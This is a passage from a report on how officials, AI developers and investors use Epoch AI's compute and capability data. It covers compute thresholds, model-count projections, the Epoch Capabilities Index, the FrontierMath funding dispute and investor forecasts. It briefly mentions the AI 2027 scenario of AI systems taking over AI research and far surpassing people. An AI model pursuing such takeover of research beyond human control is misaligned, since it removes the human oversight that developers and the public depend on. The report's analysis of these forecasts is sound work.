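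| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Funds ambitious British research | A short analysis of generations of AI chips, 2025 |
| EU AI Office | Oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models | Consultations, 2025; technical consultations, 2026 |

Only ARIA's entry names a product. The others don't show what officials asked, what Epoch's staff told them or whether anyone acted on it. Epoch AI says it prioritises work it can publish but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

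The client list may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. That could explain why the AI Security Institute appears only in the review of 2025, although it is also part of the ministry in the table's first row. The list has no prices, only a general statement that Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. In 2025 Epoch completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations for all its clients, including companies, so there can't have been many government contracts.

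Epoch AI prefers clients who make important decisions about AI, "especially in government". This makes it plausible that its advice reaches decision-makers, but doesn't show what they decided.

Epoch's staff also brief officials without charge. According to Epoch AI, in 2025 they spoke to members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, to congressional staff and to the UK's AI directorate. They also took part in the first meeting of the UK's AI Energy Council.

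Think tanks also pass the data on to governments. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch that his report on Germany's AI compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of GPU clusters, and that the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Fox names the dataset, the report and the audience, so his account is more specific than most evidence of influence. However, it does not show that the report changed policy, and Epoch chose which responses to its survey to publish.

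### Laws that use a compute threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Lawmakers use compute because it tends to rise with capability and because a developer can calculate it before anyone tests the model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can change the threshold.

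In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 1e26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 1e26 FLOP, came out in February 2025.

Some secondary accounts say that the American threshold was based on Epoch's data, but this is unverified. Confirming it would require a drafting document, or a statement from an official involved, that gives the data as a reason for the number. The timing is consistent with the claim, since the researchers who founded Epoch had published their dataset 20 months before the order. But officials could also have asked the companies directly, and 1e26 is a round number about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, the best-known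 large model of the time.

The same caution applies to the European threshold. Epoch AI discusses it as an existing rule whose feasibility its projections can help assess, not as a number it supplied.

Applying a compute threshold also requires more precise figures than choosing one. A developer knows how much compute it used, but outsiders need estimates to work out which companies the law covers. If Epoch records a model at 2e25 FLOP and grades the record "Likely", the true value could be anywhere from 2e24 to 2e26, so the model might fall below the EU's threshold or above the former American one. Regulators can use Epoch's estimates to decide which companies to ask about their compute, but can't use them to determine whether the law applies to a model close to the threshold.

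### How many models a fixed threshold would catch

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 1e26 FLOP. Its three scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many notable models they release each year and how many of those come within a factor of ten of the largest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 1e26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 1e26 by 2030 |
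| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

To produce these numbers, Epoch's researchers first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. They then assumed that other models would be spread below it much as they had been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. They drew a sample of models for each year and counted those above the threshold.

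The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly because the largest training runs keep using more compute. If the largest run of 2030 uses 1e29 FLOP, a model trained with a thousandth of that compute will still reach 1e26. Raising the threshold once would help only briefly. In the median scenario, models above 1e27 appear only about a year later than those above 1e26, and their number passes 100 by 2030. Compute in that scenario grows 4.6× a year, so a threshold would have to rise tenfold about every 18 months to keep pace.

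The wide range in the table is based on both data and forecasts from 13 Epoch staff, which the researchers used to help set the scenarios. They cut the projected investment in the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that their first versions implied unreasonable demand for electricity. Even the revised aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts for training in 2030, which they considered unlikely.

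A regulator might also count models differently. The projections count DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company made R1 by training V3 further, but a law might count them as two. The projections also leave out models that aren't notable. This matters little for thresholds near the frontier, but for one a thousand times lower, the true total could easily be four times as high. The projections don't cover how many companies would be affected. Two hundred models would be much easier to supervise if they came from ten developers rather than a hundred, and the researchers named the number of developers as a subject for further work.

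The projection for the start of 2027 will soon be partly testable. It covers only models whose compute Epoch can estimate, so if developers disclose less, the recorded count could fall short even if they have trained as many large models as Epoch projected.

The researchers concluded that regulators with a fixed threshold would need to either expand their capacity or raise the threshold over time. They didn't recommend either option, in keeping with Epoch's rule against recommending policies. They thanked an official at the UK technology ministry for his support and input throughout the project.

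Whether to raise the threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few most advanced models has to rise with the frontier. But if the aim is to catch every model above some level of danger, raising it could be a mistake, because better algorithms make a given amount of compute more powerful. Epoch AI quotes estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.8× to 5.3× a year. At those rates, a training run of 1e26 FLOP five years from now would be equivalent to one of between 1.9e27 and 4.2e29 FLOP with today's methods. On this view, a fixed threshold is already becoming too lenient, even as the number of models above it grows.

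### When many reports share one source

The safety report and the AI Index broadly agree on how fast AI is growing, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both take their main compute figures from Epoch. If Epoch's staff consistently underestimate the compute of secret models, both reports will be wrong in the same direction, and an official who compares them won't find the error.

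Epoch's good reputation makes this more likely to go unnoticed. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch AI that "all camps" trust it highly, at least in federal policy circles in Washington. A source that both sides accept can settle arguments about facts, but neither side then has much reason to check the numbers.

Officials may cite Epoch's figures because they have few alternatives. Stanford HAI notes that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it. The alternatives to Epoch's data often measure something else. For example, the AI Index takes the number of data centres in each country from the company Cloudscene, whose total of 5,427 American sites counts a small server building the same as a gigawatt campus.

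In its technical supplement, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a source other than Epoch for an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text on the public internet. Epoch's estimate of the usable stock is 40 times larger, and Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The two estimates may define quality differently, but the report doesn't mention the conflict.

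Public bodies collect some of the relevant data. In *Energy and AI*, the IEA (2025) set out to fill a gap in the debate with its own data collection and analysis. It has since measured 17% growth in data centres' electricity use in 2025 (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). These figures are a partial check on Epoch's estimates of power capacity, but they cover every kind of data centre and don't show how much compute went into any model. The IEA also depends on what companies choose to tell it, and has asked the technology industry for more systematic disclosure.

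The EU's reporting threshold may provide the best check on Epoch's estimates of training compute. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission when a model reaches 1e25 FLOP, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. If developers comply, the AI Office will get directly from them the figures that Epoch has to estimate, and outsiders will be able to compare the published list with the models that Epoch places above 1e25 FLOP.

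## How do AI developers use and pay for Epoch's work?

AI developers know how much compute they use, but they know less about how their unreleased models compare with their rivals'. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use Epoch's research to make such comparisons. Both have adopted the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. Developers also pay Epoch, mostly to write or run tests.

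### Comparing unreleased models

Rohin Shah, one of the Google DeepMind researchers who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, told Epoch AI that Google DeepMind uses the paper's method "to understand capabilities of our internal models" and that this supports many kinds of decisions, though he gave no example. Google DeepMind was also extending the method to forecast dangerous capabilities, but Shah wasn't sure he would use the result. He helped develop the method, and Epoch published his statement as a testimonial, so a favourable account is to be expected. Still, his statement is better evidence of use than a citation because he is describing what his own company does.

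Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models had risen by 0.55 units a year on the scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. A developer that places an unreleased model on the scale can therefore estimate the model's lead or lag in months.

The researchers also related capability to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. They used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and fitted this formula, which gives the time in minutes:

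time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

The time horizon comes out at about three hours for GPT-5 (capability *C* = 2.65) and about four minutes for GPT-4 (*C* = 1.60). Capability explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Rivals may learn something about a developer's priorities from benchmarks where its models do better or worse than their overall capability predicts. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves more than text. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different skills.

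### Anthropic's check for faster progress

Anthropic describes its use of the index in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The company adapted Epoch's code to make the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and external benchmarks, so AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

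Anthropic uses the AECI to help judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Staff plot the score of each record-setting Claude model against time, split the series at a chosen date, and fit a straight line to each part:

slope ratio = later growth per year / earlier growth per year

A ratio of 2 means capability is growing twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried three split points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

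Anthropic nevertheless concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. Staff who had worked on Mythos Preview attributed the gains they could identify to human research, with little help from AI. Technical staff surveyed said the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because testing ideas also takes compute. Some staff had claimed early on that the model had made major research contributions on its own, but these turned out to be smaller or less independent than they had thought.

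The most important factor was that staff who worked with the model day to day didn't think it was close to replacing senior researchers. The index gave Anthropic a reason to look for acceleration but couldn't show what caused it. It was also imprecise, because few benchmarks were hard enough for the new model and the result depended on which ones the company included. Outsiders can't check the main explanation because Anthropic considers the details of the research too sensitive to publish.

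Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, not because of the index. The company said its safety policy hadn't required the restriction.

Both companies use Epoch's method for comparing capabilities, not its estimates of chips or electricity. In describing these uses, neither Shah nor Anthropic mentions a training run, chip order or power contract that changed because of Epoch's data.

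### What the companies have paid for

The table shows what AI developers have paid for, according to Epoch AI's client list and its review of 2025.

| Company | Trend research | Benchmarks | Model evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | None listed | FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (2024/25), and its hardest tier (2025); an audit of FrontierMath (2026); a verifier for a set of open mathematical problems (2026) | None listed |
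| Google DeepMind | The Rosetta Stone paper and *AI in 2030* (2025) | None listed | Gemini Deep Think's mathematics (2025); an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | None listed | None listed | Grok 4's mathematics (2025) |
| Anthropic | None listed | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) | None listed |

Only Google DeepMind appears as a buyer of trend research. The other three developers paid for tests. A developer can use a good test to advertise a model and to improve the next one.

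Epoch discloses the amounts of most of its large donations but not of its payments for work it did for companies. The donations it lists for 2025 add up to about $10 million, close to the $10.3 million it reported raising from donors and collaborators. Either paid work brought in very little, Epoch counts client fees separately, or it spreads its grants over several years. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Epoch depends on AI companies, although Epoch says most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

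### The FrontierMath contract

In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns the solution, so a computer can mark it.

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. The agreement had these terms:

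- OpenAI owns the problems and can see them and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch can't share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly.

Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch but didn't get it until shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not say then who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

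The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, when a contractor on the project published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong. Epoch had required contributors to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email or write them up in online editors. Many contributors assumed that only Epoch would see the finished problem set. The contractor believed that some of the paper's named authors hadn't known about OpenAI's funding.

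Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in the comments that this was a mistake. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians "a non-negotiable part of our agreement with OpenAI". Fortune (2025) reported his apology on 21 January.

Besiroglu said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing who paid or that OpenAI could see the data. In a later clarification, Epoch said the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying. It had told some of them, and Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that it had told only those who asked. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why many contributors didn't know that any AI company was involved.

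Epoch's early account of the holdout set was also misleading. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch had a set OpenAI hadn't seen, which "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said staff were still developing it. He believed OpenAI's 25% score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set. Under the terms Epoch later published, OpenAI would also receive the holdout problems, though not their solutions.

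### What critics feared OpenAI could do

The worry was that OpenAI might train a model on the answers. Besiroglu said the company had agreed not to, but only verbally, and several commenters urged him to get the promise in writing. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that a written promise would help much, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

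Other commenters under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* were more concerned about uses the promise didn't cover. A developer can test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score, without ever training on a problem. It could do this far less often if it had to send each model to Epoch for marking. Some contributors may have thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, but on this view they had given OpenAI a tool for building it faster.

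In response, an OpenAI researcher said that OpenAI hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, according to a timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. The researcher said that staff had downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing its final version. If that is right, access to the problems didn't help o3. But the statement doesn't cover later models, which OpenAI developed when it already had the problems.

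Some of Epoch's critics did not object to the deal itself. One commenter objected only that Epoch had concealed OpenAI's funding and its access to the solutions. Another explained how access could speed up OpenAI's research but thought the benefit of informing the public was probably greater. In their view, Epoch could have avoided most of the harm by being open from the start. Other critics thought the benchmark would speed up dangerous research, and disclosure would have addressed that concern only by letting contributors refuse to take part.

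### What the scores show

Epoch published its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model solved about 10% of the problems, far below the 25% OpenAI had reported the previous December. Dataconomy (2025) suggests that Epoch may have used different test settings or a different version of o3. OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score came from letting the model use a lot of compute while answering. The gap therefore isn't evidence of cheating, but anyone who took the December figure as a guide to the model OpenAI eventually released would have expected too much.

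The holdout sets allow a more direct test of whether OpenAI's models learned from the solutions. If they did, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has than on the held-out ones. The table gives results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4, which Epoch completed in 2025, is the hardest set.

| Model and problem set | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, Epoch holds them back |
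| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce, though those problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, the gap is in the direction cheating would produce, but Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The test would also miss a modest advantage, because Epoch holds back only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 and a gap would have to reach about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing other companies' models on the same two groups of problems would help to separate an advantage for OpenAI from a difference in difficulty.

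Although OpenAI had the solutions, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the leader on Tier 4 in June 2026, with 88%.

### New rules and a corrected benchmark

After the January criticism, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. In June 2025 it also committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and to giving AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by offering any company access for a fee. Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath results.

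The ownership and access rules do not apply to Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned before they took effect. OpenAI has exclusive access to 28 of Tier 4's 48 original private problems, and only Epoch has access to the other 20. This is a stronger safeguard than in the earlier tiers, where OpenAI can read every problem. The funding and the exclusive access now appear on the benchmark's public page.

In 2026 OpenAI paid for an audit of the FrontierMath data. On 12 June Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Staff corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5. They corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 338 problems in all.

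A model that solves a problem correctly loses marks if the answer key is wrong, so the old scores tended to be too low. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose with the corrections while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The old scores are therefore still useful for comparing models with each other, but not as absolute percentages. Both scores for o3 come from the uncorrected problems, as do those in the table above. An increase from an old score to a new one partly reflects the corrections.

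### Can a paid supplier be a neutral source?

Epoch measures companies that pay it. FrontierMath is one of several dozen benchmarks that feed into the ECI, so a test that one developer commissioned and owns slightly affects a ranking of all the companies. Clients can also influence which subjects Epoch studies. Sevilla wrote that partnerships help Epoch find more urgent projects. This is useful when clients ask good questions, but it may steer staff towards questions that companies want answered.

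Epoch AI replies that it wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and considers this when choosing partners. It says it wants to be able to state what it believes "independently of who funded the research". It sets its prices so that donors don't subsidise companies, and puts any profit into its mission. Editorial independence wasn't among the five questions about partners that Sevilla listed in June 2025, though he promised that Epoch would always share what the data showed.

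Epoch's test of o3 supports this reply. Epoch published a score less than half of what OpenAI had advertised, while it was still working for OpenAI on Tier 4. But editorial independence wouldn't have prevented the FrontierMath failure. Nobody has shown that OpenAI changed a result. The problems were what the contract let OpenAI own, see and keep confidential, and what Epoch chose not to tell its contributors. The later rules on ownership, access and disclosure address those problems more directly.

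Readers can check some of the work that AI developers fund more easily than the rest. Google DeepMind funded the Rosetta Stone paper, but the code is public, so a sceptic can rerun the analysis with other benchmarks. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, and under the 2025 terms an outside mathematician would need OpenAI's written permission to inspect the commissioned ones. Most users therefore had to trust the answer keys until Epoch's audit found errors.

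Epoch also has a financial interest in the industry because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that these investments would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. Epoch would also profit if investors grew more optimistic about AI, which its own research on scaling might encourage. It discloses the policy, but its explanation leaves out the companies and amounts.

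Testing models before release could create a different kind of dependence. In June 2025 Sevilla worried that confidentiality agreements might stop Epoch from sharing what it learned. Epoch has since tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. It published scores for GPT-5.4 with a note on OpenAI's funding and access. Anthropic wrote that it had used findings from Epoch and METR in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, but it didn't specify which findings came from Epoch when it described the external testing.

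## How do investors and forecasters use the figures?

The two investment firms on Epoch AI's client list paid for research and advice, while AI developers mostly pay it for tests. Epoch lists "Research on RL scaling trends" for Sequoia Capital Global Equities in 2025, and "Consultations" for AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, in 2025 and 2026. Neither entry includes the fee or any findings.

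Epoch AI has openly courted investors. In its 2025 mission statement, Sevilla called access to current data on AI trends "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere". Epoch, which holds some AI shares, planned further work for investors in 2026.

### What the two clients wanted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A fund that owns shares in chip companies has an interest in how well it scales. Continued gains from RL would give developers a reason to keep buying chips even after the supply of new text runs short, but that reason would disappear if the gains levelled off early. In the same year, Epoch AI published a newsletter analysis on much the same subject, how far reasoning models could scale, but Epoch AI doesn't connect the analysis to Sequoia's commission.

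Bridgewater's interest is harder to guess. According to Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence*, the goal of AIA Labs is to use AI "to generate returns in the market". Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* describes building an "artificial investor" that would match or beat human experts at everything investors do. The firm's staff might have asked Epoch which parts of the AI industry were likely to grow. They might equally have asked what the models inside their own system would be able to do in a year, which has little to do with buying AI shares.

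Clients can receive private reports from Epoch AI on how its research applies to their situation. For some earlier clients, Epoch delivered a private report and then published the data it had collected for the project. If it does the same for investors, they will be paying for the interpretation, since their competitors will be able to get the data for free.

There is no public evidence of whether either firm traded on Epoch's work or, if so, whether it bought or sold. Research on scaling can lead a fund to do either.

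### Five of Epoch's trends in BOND's slides

Other investors use the free data. *Trends* (Meeker, Simons and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the venture-capital firm BOND, contains more than 300 slides on the growth of AI. Five slides near the front reproduce Epoch's figures to support the claim that technological change is happening faster than ever.

BOND gives growth as a percentage increase. An increase of 360% a year is added to the original amount, so it means growth of 4.6× a year, not 3.6×. The table converts all five rates to multiples and lists them beside what Epoch's researchers have published about the same trends.

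| Trend | BOND's rate per year | As a multiple | Range or limitation in the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | +260% | 3.6× | 2.4× (1.9× to 3.0×) in Villalobos and colleagues' set of models |
| Training compute | +360% | 4.6× | 5× (4× to 6×) for frontier language models since 2020 |
| Algorithmic progress | +200% | 3× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | +150% | 2.5× | The dataset covers 10% to 20% of world capacity |
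| New models above 1e23 FLOP | +167% | 2.7× | The threshold is fixed while typical compute rises |

Meeker and colleagues name Epoch as the source on each slide, define a FLOP, and explain which models count as notable. But they state all five rates without a range. The nearest thing to a warning is a general remark in the introduction that outside organisations use "methodologies they deem to be effective".

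The omission matters most for algorithmic progress. Over the nine years in BOND's chart, algorithms would have become about 20,000 times more efficient at 3× a year, and about 200 times or about 16 million times more efficient at the ends of the published range. For training data, BOND's rate is above the top of Villalobos and colleagues' range. The two figures describe different sets of models, but over the fifteen years in BOND's heading, growth of 3.6× a year leads to a total about 440 times larger than growth of 2.4× a year.

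None of this undermines BOND's broad claim, because even the low end of the range for compute growth is extremely fast. But an investor would need the ranges to work out when a particular capability would arrive and what a company would be worth by then.

The slide headings also present the trends as a causal chain, in which growth in data "led to" growth in compute, then gains from algorithms, better supercomputers and finally more "powerful" models. Epoch's charts show only that these things grew over overlapping periods. Part of the order is also implausible, because a developer needs the larger supercomputer before it can do the larger training run. "Powerful" overstates what the last slide counts, since Grok 3, the model labelled on BOND's compute chart, used more than a thousand times the compute a model needs to be included on that slide.

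Another venture firm, Air Street Capital, writes that "more predictable gains are driving more investment" in a letter introducing its annual *State of AI Report* (Air Street Press, 2025). The letter gives doubling times for capability per dollar of 3.4 months for Google and 5.8 months for OpenAI. It includes no ranges and doesn't name Epoch, but it does show why trend data appeals to investors. If they believe that spending will reliably buy better models, they have less reason to wait for the results of one round before paying for the next.

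### What company accounts leave out

Investors can already learn a great deal about AI spending from company accounts. In *Smothering Heights*, a report for J.P. Morgan clients, Cembalest (2026) used accounts and Bloomberg data to calculate that Meta's capital and research spending was 70% of its revenue, compared with 10% at the median large American company. He also traced the financing of Hyperion, Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana. A joint venture, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, is building the site with $27 billion of borrowed money that doesn't appear as Meta's debt. Including that debt raises Meta's net debt from 37% to 63% of its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

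Epoch's satellite images and permits can help show how far construction has progressed, which the accounts don't. Epoch expects Hyperion to be running at large scale by January 2028, while Cembalest writes that Meta's leases begin when the site is finished in 2029. Both could be right if Meta opens the site in stages. A holder of the joint venture's bonds could use the images to spot a delay before the companies announce it.

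Site data could also help to test companies' promises. According to Cembalest, OpenAI has committed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year, which it doesn't yet earn, for computing facilities that will need 4.5 gigawatts of power and that Oracle hasn't yet built. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists OpenAI's total capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. The Oracle contract alone is for more than twice that 2025 total. The comparison is rough, since Epoch thinks OpenAI's figures cover only the computing equipment, and Oracle's may also include cooling.

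Investors can use Epoch AI's chip data to learn how much computing power lies behind a company's revenue. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. This helps show how quickly Google is building an alternative to Nvidia's chips. The estimate is much less useful for predicting Broadcom's sales, because it starts from Broadcom's accounts. If an analyst multiplied the number of chips by their price and got close to Broadcom's revenue, that would not confirm either figure. There is a similar circularity between the 2024 scaling report and the industry forecasts it used.

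The estimates may therefore be more useful to investors in neighbouring industries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips by May 2026. At that share, a 30% rise in memory prices would add about 20% to component costs, which would matter to shareholders in both chip designers and memory makers.

### Who uses the chips

Investors can learn more from outside estimates about private companies than about listed ones, because private companies publish far less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. An investor who fears that one of them will run out of money can use that share to judge how much chip demand depends on them.

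In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Josh You argues that the leading developers could take a much larger share of AI compute within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how quickly the world makes chips, so their models might improve more slowly and their revenue might grow more slowly. To avoid this, the industry would have to speed up its spending on AI infrastructure, which is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

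xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An investor who assumed that xAI used every chip SpaceX owned would overestimate xAI's resources and underestimate Anthropic's and Google's. The same page puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

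Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, was not public in mid-2026. The company had filed a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, but the draft was confidential. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, therefore inferred the margin from compute costs. Anthropic spent 71 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second, which implies margins of 29% and 44%. Rolfes calculated that Anthropic would need a margin of 40–50% and revenue of at least $345 billion in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. With a margin below 35%, his estimate of the company's value fell by 70% or more.

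Epoch's later finding that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter allows a quick check. To keep a 40% margin by Rolfes's method, compute can cost no more than 60 cents per dollar, so

quarterly revenue needed ≈ $10 billion / 0.60 ≈ $17 billion

If Anthropic earned less than that, its margin was below the range the valuation required. The method probably understates the margin, because it counts all compute as a cost of serving customers, while accountants would normally count compute used to develop new models as research. The check also came late because Epoch published its figure in November, after the quarter had ended.

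Estimates for private companies are uncertain, and Epoch AI gives investors the uncertainty ranges that BOND's slides left out. It publishes the median and a 90% range at every step of its calculation of each developer's compute. An analyst can carry the range through to the valuation.

### Two influential forecasts

Many investors encounter Epoch's data through other people's forecasts. Two of the most widely read are *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. Sevilla has written that both rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with their perspectives. *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and soon far surpassing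 people.

In his main argument, Aschenbrenner added up gains in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, measured in powers of ten. He used Epoch's estimates of training compute to trace the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He then added algorithmic progress of about half a power of ten (3.2×) a year, drawing on Epoch's studies of image recognition and language models. At that rate, algorithms become 100 times more efficient in four years. The range that Ho and colleagues published for language models implies a gain of between about 10 and about 1,600 times over the same period.

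He then added his own judgements about how much more useful models would become with better tools and more time to work, and about what a system with that much effective compute could do. Epoch's data can't settle either question, so Sevilla can accept most of the inputs and still reject the conclusion.

For *AI 2027*, Epoch AI points to the supplement on "takeoff", meaning how quickly AI would improve once it did most AI research itself. Such a forecast starts from the current rate of software progress, because any speed-up multiplies that rate. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told Epoch that his group used the Epoch Capabilities Index to determine the recent rate of software progress, which became a parameter in a later model. The index can't have been an input to the original scenario, because Epoch launched it in October 2025, six months after *AI 2027*.

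Lifland's statement is unusually good evidence of use because Lifland names the figure and explains where it enters the calculation. It also shows that if the index overstated recent progress, the model would start from too high a rate and predict too fast a takeoff, even if the rest of the model were right.

### From a forecast to a fund

Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund with the same name as his essay. In January 2025 he also gave Epoch AI $200,000 for a "Pilot for New Benchmark", about 2% of what Epoch raised that year. Epoch records the grant as awarded through Manifund, a charity that lets individuals direct grants. The money paid for work on testing models, and the record doesn't link it to his fund or to any research on chips or data centres.

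The fund is the most plausible case of Epoch's figures influencing investment, because Aschenbrenner used the data to build a forecast and then managed money. The evidence for cause and effect is still weak, since he had worked at OpenAI and could have formed a similar view of scaling without Epoch. Stronger evidence would be a record of a decision, such as a letter to the fund's investors that gives one of Epoch's estimates as the reason for a purchase, along with proof that the fund would have acted differently without the estimate.

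Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance and policy grants at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, told Epoch AI that the funder's grantmaking strategy depends heavily on when advanced AI will arrive, and that Epoch's reports were a "frequent source of parameter value estimates" for its analysis of that question. He didn't name a grant that the figures had changed. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's largest donor, so it had reason to speak well of Epoch's work.

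## Why did Epoch publish openly, and what did early critics say?

*Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the organisation on 27 June on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good, many of whom worry about advanced AI. Two days later, a reader there asked whether Epoch's work might make people keener to build bigger models.

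### A question about hype

The reader, who used the name ofer, thought that analyses of AI's future could be "extremely beneficial", partly because publishing them informs many people. But ofer also thought that getting many people more excited about scaling could be "counterproductive". ofer asked how Epoch chose its topics and how to present them, and pointed out that *The Economist* had shown its work under the title "The blessings of scale". ofer did not claim that the article had done more harm than good.

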